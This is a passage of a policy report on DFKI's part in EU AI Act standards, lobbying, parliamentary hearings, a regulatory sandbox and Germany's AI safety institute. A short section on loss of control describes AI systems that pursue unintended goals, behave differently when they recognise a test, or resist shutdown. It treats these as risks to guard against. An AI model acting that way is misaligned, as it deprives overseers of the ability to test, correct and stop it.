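For companies with high-risk systems, the most important standards come from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023, the Commission asked for them by April 2025. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline. In DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, its information technology committee reported serious difficulty reaching consensus and expected to miss the Commission's deadline.

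CEN and CENELEC normally send a draft standard out for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and their members then hold a formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary rule, meant to save time, that removes the need for the vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a company could be following a standard with known, uncorrected faults.

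The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. Like ISO/IEC 42006, EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, and it sets no threshold that the product itself must meet.

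Other standards were further behind. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May 2026. So did a draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which was then due to be published in January 2027. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI, which gives the committees more time.

DFKI's role in this stage is much harder to establish than its role in the roadmap. DIN's annual report names the chair of the German AI committee, the three deputies and the heads of its working groups, but not their employers. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it held no documents showing the affiliation of JTC 21's experts. DFKI researchers may well be among them, but there is no public list to check.

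### Who can take part

In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in a 2016 judgment, and that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

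The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that it reviews the finished standards before citing them. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless called for more openness, as the title of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

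Cost and time are further obstacles. DIN charges €1,350 before tax for a seat on a committee or working group in 2026. Public authorities, professors and public research institutes pay nothing, but DIN mentions no such exemption for charities or campaign groups. In 2025 the German AI committee met eight times and its four working groups met a total of 35 times. To follow all of this work, an organisation would have to pay €6,750 a year and send someone to 43 meetings. The fee is a minor expense for Microsoft or Bosch, but in a group with five employees the meetings could take up much of one person's job.

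The recruitment figures are consistent with this. DIN's breakdown appears to list 109 of the 346 experts who joined through the second edition under large companies and 19 under foundations, associations and other non-profit bodies.

There have been some attempts to widen participation. The 2021 coordination group included members from the metalworkers' union IG Metall and the civil society organisation Superrr Lab, whereas the earlier steering group had no union member. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews the committee's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter is meant to help outsiders follow the work, but it doesn't cover the cost of taking part.

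The roadmap's working group on sociotechnical systems dealt with how people and AI work together and with humane working conditions. Of the roadmap's six main recommendations, the one closest to this subject was to treat people as part of the system in every phase, from design to use. This could bring the needs of employees and users into a standard even when they have no representative on the committee, provided that the experts on the committee ask them. The recommendation was the only one of the six for which DIN could report nothing beyond discussion by December 2024.

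## DFKI in the debates on the EU AI Act and AI safety

People from DFKI joined the political debate over what the EU AI Act should require, mostly under their own names. The Lobbyregister has listed DFKI as a research institution since February 2022, so the company can lobby in its own right, but it is unclear whether it has ever adopted a common position on the Act. The closest thing to one is a general statement about trustworthy AI that both supporters and critics of the Act could agree with. In it, DFKI argues that regulation alone does not create trust and that AI also needs verifiable guarantees.

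### Krüger on innovation and investment

Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, has commented on the Act more often than most of his colleagues. In June 2022 he wrote a guest article, *Transparent AI as a success factor for the EU* (Krüger, 2022), for a publication of the business newspaper Handelsblatt. That August, he told the journalist Corinna Visser that the law could make Europe a global pioneer, but that regulation must not stifle innovation. He also saw room for improvement in the draft.

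In April 2023 he called on the EU to coordinate the Act with the United States, according to Table.Media's *DFKI CEO* (2023). Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, made a fuller case for coordination at a parliamentary hearing a month later. He recommended that the EU agree the Act's new rules on risk management with the other G7 countries, because similar rules in the United States would reduce the disadvantage to European companies. Existing law on data protection and discrimination would apply in the meantime. But Hacker was unsure whether the United States would ever adopt such rules.

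In January 2025, Krüger said that Germany and Europe should invest more in safety technology and promote innovation, and should not rely on regulation alone to contain risks, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). At a Berlin technology fair, he argued that companies focusing on trustworthy AI would benefit from regulatory certainty and growing international demand, according to DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*. Paul Lukowicz, who heads a DFKI research department, has likewise called transparency and ethical principles a potential competitive advantage for Europe.

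None of this amounts to opposing the Act. Krüger wants public money for research alongside the rules, which would also benefit DFKI.

### Kellermann in the Bundestag

On 24 May 2023 the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, questioned ten experts on generative AI. One of them was Christian Kellermann, a professor at a Berlin university of applied sciences and a senior researcher at DFKI. The Social Democrats had proposed him, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023). He signed his written statement with DFKI and two other affiliations, so he spoke as an individual expert, not as DFKI's delegate.

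Kellermann's main subject was work. His *Anwendungsmöglichkeiten von Foundation Models und Auswirkungen auf Arbeit und Beschäftigung* (2023) examined forecasts such as a Goldman Sachs study often quoted as predicting the loss of 300 million jobs. The Goldman Sachs analysts used a database that breaks occupations down into tasks and rates their difficulty. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to difficulty level 4 out of 7, then counted the work that AI could partly automate. In a similar projection for the United States, OpenAI researchers estimated that language models would affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%.

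Kellermann objected that the databases miss tacit knowledge, which people build up through experience even in routine jobs. For example, an experienced machine operator may hear that a bearing is wearing out, but listening isn't on any list of tasks. The forecasts also assumed that companies would fully adopt the technology, regardless of their circumstances or the law. He concluded that the studies could not show how many jobs AI would replace. AI has become far more capable since then, so the assumed limit at level 4 is out of date. His point about adoption still holds, because it does not depend on what the models can do.

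He wanted the AI Act to distinguish between uses when assessing risk. In education, he considered it low-risk for a teacher to prepare material with generative AI and take responsibility for it. He thought automatic grading and advice from chatbots needed more caution. The final Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), Kellermann also recommended that companies, including smaller ones, involve employees when developing and introducing AI. He told the committee that works councils, which employees elect, often know a company's processes and training needs more precisely than its management does. Asked about workers in Kenya and elsewhere who filter out disturbing content for one or two dollars an hour, he said that Europe should treat the training of language models as a supply-chain issue. Like Krüger,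 he thought that European values could be a selling point.

### Regulating models or their uses

The other experts at the hearing disagreed about where regulation should begin. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, wanted as little regulation as possible. He compared the draft to holding computer manufacturers responsible for malicious letters people write on their machines. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford argued that some risks, such as bias and poor explainability, are present in a model wherever people use it. She compared a model to clay that may be toxic before anyone has made a vase from it, and wanted developers, product makers and users to share liability.

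The main dispute in the final negotiations on the Act concerned foundation models, the large models on which other developers build their products. According to Bareis (2023), the talks stalled on 10 November 2023 because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for these models. The European Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

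German industry associations mostly sided with the three governments, though not to the same degree. Bitkom, which represents the digital industry, supported their plan for regulated self-regulation. It argued that a model's size does not measure its risk and that a provider cannot foresee every application. The German AI Association (2023) also wanted the Act to focus on high-risk uses, but it accepted a defined list of minimum duties for model developers. Many smaller companies build on other firms' models, and without proper documentation they would face liability risks they could not manage.

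Hacker opposed self-regulation. He told a press briefing held by the Science Media Center (2023) that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it loses interest, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. The agreement of December 2023 made rules for general-purpose models binding. Bitkom complained that the agreement regulated a technology regardless of its use and would hold European companies back. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, was milder and welcomed the deal in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a step towards legal certainty.

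It is unclear which side Krüger took. In 2024 he complained about the secrecy of model providers, which suggests some sympathy for documentation duties, but he was writing about what researchers need, not about the compromise.

### The case for rules before the technology is ready

At the 2023 hearing, Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI, said companies often told her that the requirements for AI were technically impossible to meet. She answered that if nobody could build a car with brakes, people would give up the car rather than the brakes. This argument is also the best reply to Krüger. Muller wanted independent bodies to assess high-risk systems as well. The draft let providers assess most of these systems themselves.

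Krüger proposes more research to address the technical shortcomings of current AI, whereas Muller's reasoning implies that the systems should not be used until that research has succeeded. Public investment can produce a better safety method, but a company has little reason to pay to use it if its competitors can leave it out. Even the commercial advantage Krüger expects depends partly on law, because customers can rarely check for themselves whether a system is trustworthy.

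Waiting also has drawbacks. Hacker asked the committee whether Europeans really wanted to do without a medical AI that was saving lives elsewhere. He and Rasmus Rothe, who chaired the German AI Association, also warned that large American companies could afford to comply much more easily than small European ones. If they are right, strict rules could even help Google and Microsoft, which are both DFKI shareholders.

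Rothe feared that detailed rules would be obsolete within a few years and proposed private certification bodies for AI, similar to the TÜV. These bodies would still need the test methods DFKI is working on. Research and regulation therefore depend on each other, and the disagreement is over whether companies may sell a high-risk system before anyone can test it properly.

The EU has since postponed that decision. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. During the negotiations, the BDI, the federation of German industry, had asked the EU to separate the postponement from the rest of the proposal.

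The delay spares companies from complying before most of the harmonised standards are ready, but job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against faulty selection software.

### CRAI, a sandbox for smaller companies

DFKI's research project CRAI is meant to help smaller companies, which often lack the money and expertise to work out what the Act requires of them. DFKI calls the project a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms and regulators try out an AI system and the rules that apply to it.

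Medium-sized companies, researchers and regulators take part. Together they develop prototypes and reference solutions, and evaluate the models for transparency, explainability and fairness. The solutions also have to perform well, comply with the law and make economic sense. In a sandbox, for example, a manufacturer that wants to use AI to rank job applicants could find out during development, when changes are still inexpensive, which data it has to check and which records it has to keep. The regulators could learn which requirements are unclear or impractical.

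Oliver Thomas, who heads the responsible DFKI department, says the participants are developing practical guidelines for the AI Act and the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data. DFKI also promises scientific publications and an online platform with training materials, evaluation tools and "certified AI models". In its project description, DFKI reports no results and does not name the companies or authorities involved. It also does not specify who would certify the models or against which standard.

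Bitkom (2025) has asked the EU to let sandboxes grant a presumption of conformity, so that the law would treat a system that had passed through one as meeting the relevant requirements. This would give small companies a strong reason to take part, but it would be risky if the people who helped build a prototype also judged it. The Act makes national authorities responsible for official sandboxes, and a research project such as CRAI could supply those authorities with methods without deciding which systems pass.

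### When human oversight works

Under the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

At FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, researchers presented a study of when a person can intervene in a running system. DFKI counts the study as part of CERTAIN's work and reports that it covered technical requirements, especially explainability, and non-technical ones.

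Both kinds matter for the Act. A doctor who reviews an AI system's treatment recommendations can hardly spot a mistake if the system gives no reasons, which is a matter of technical design. But good explanations are of little use if the hospital allows her 20 seconds per patient or expects her to justify every disagreement. The hospital can make oversight ineffective through the way it organises the work, even if the provider delivers a system with a working stop button.

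People may also trust a system too much. In his statement to the Bundestag, Kellermann cited a 2022 experiment in which people who programmed with an AI assistant left more security flaws in their code but believed they had left fewer. Newer models write much better code, but fewer errors can make users even less watchful. Kellermann suggested training assistants to point out ambiguities and borderline cases instead of satisfying the user as quickly as possible. A test of human oversight should therefore include the reviewer, for example by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

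### The International AI Safety Report

Krüger has also taken part in an international review of the risks of general-purpose AI, which the British government started in 2023. The German government appointed him as its representative among the 96 experts who worked on the January 2025 edition, and DFKI names him as a contributor to the 2026 edition.

When the 2025 edition appeared, Krüger said he saw the greatest danger in faulty systems. He warned that AI that does not work as people intend could gradually influence society once it had become an important part of everyday life. DFKI's announcement gives examples from the report, such as systems that invent facts, ignore context or produce biased results because their training data is mostly in English. It also lists criminal misuse, violations of privacy, environmental damage and a growing gap between countries. It mentions loss of control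 only briefly, as a controversial point.

A faulty system does its task badly, for instance by giving thousands of users the same wrong medical advice. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, which could happen even with one that is very good at its task but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Better training data and testing for errors help prevent faults. To guard against loss of control, developers also need to check whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, and make sure they can still shut it down if it resists.

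Krüger's wording is broad enough to include both problems, but his main remedy, neurosymbolic systems, addresses reliability. His colleague Meyer-Vitali recommends them too. Prioritizing reliability made sense for the chatbots of early 2025, whose errors already affected many people. It fits today's agents less well, because they can work for long periods without supervision, and someone has to be able to stop them. In the same announcement, DFKI said it was also interested in preventing agents from causing harm.

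### The German AI safety institute

Loss of control is more prominent in proposals for Germany's new AI safety institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for the institute to study this risk along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The government's first phase is narrower, focusing on the safety and security of advanced models.

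On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to found the institute. Its tasks include assessing AI risks and examining laws for use in a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It officially launched in Berlin on 31 August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), although a small core team was already working at the beginning of that month. The institute is meant to give the government technical advice and has no power to enforce the AI Act.

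The core of the KI-Sicherheitsinstitut (AISI) draws on two federal authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, so DFKI is not part of it. In October 2026 the government still had no concrete plans for AISI's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). DFKI could therefore still take on a role later and contribute its experience with safety tests for language models, such as the multilingual M-ALERT. But some of DFKI's shareholders develop models that AISI may want to evaluate, so the government would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

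Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of setting up the institute as a GmbH owned by the federal government, and connect this legal form with pay and flexibility. DFKI's pay dispute suggests that the legal form alone would not allow the institute to compete with technology companies for researchers. The institute would probably also need an exemption from public pay rules.
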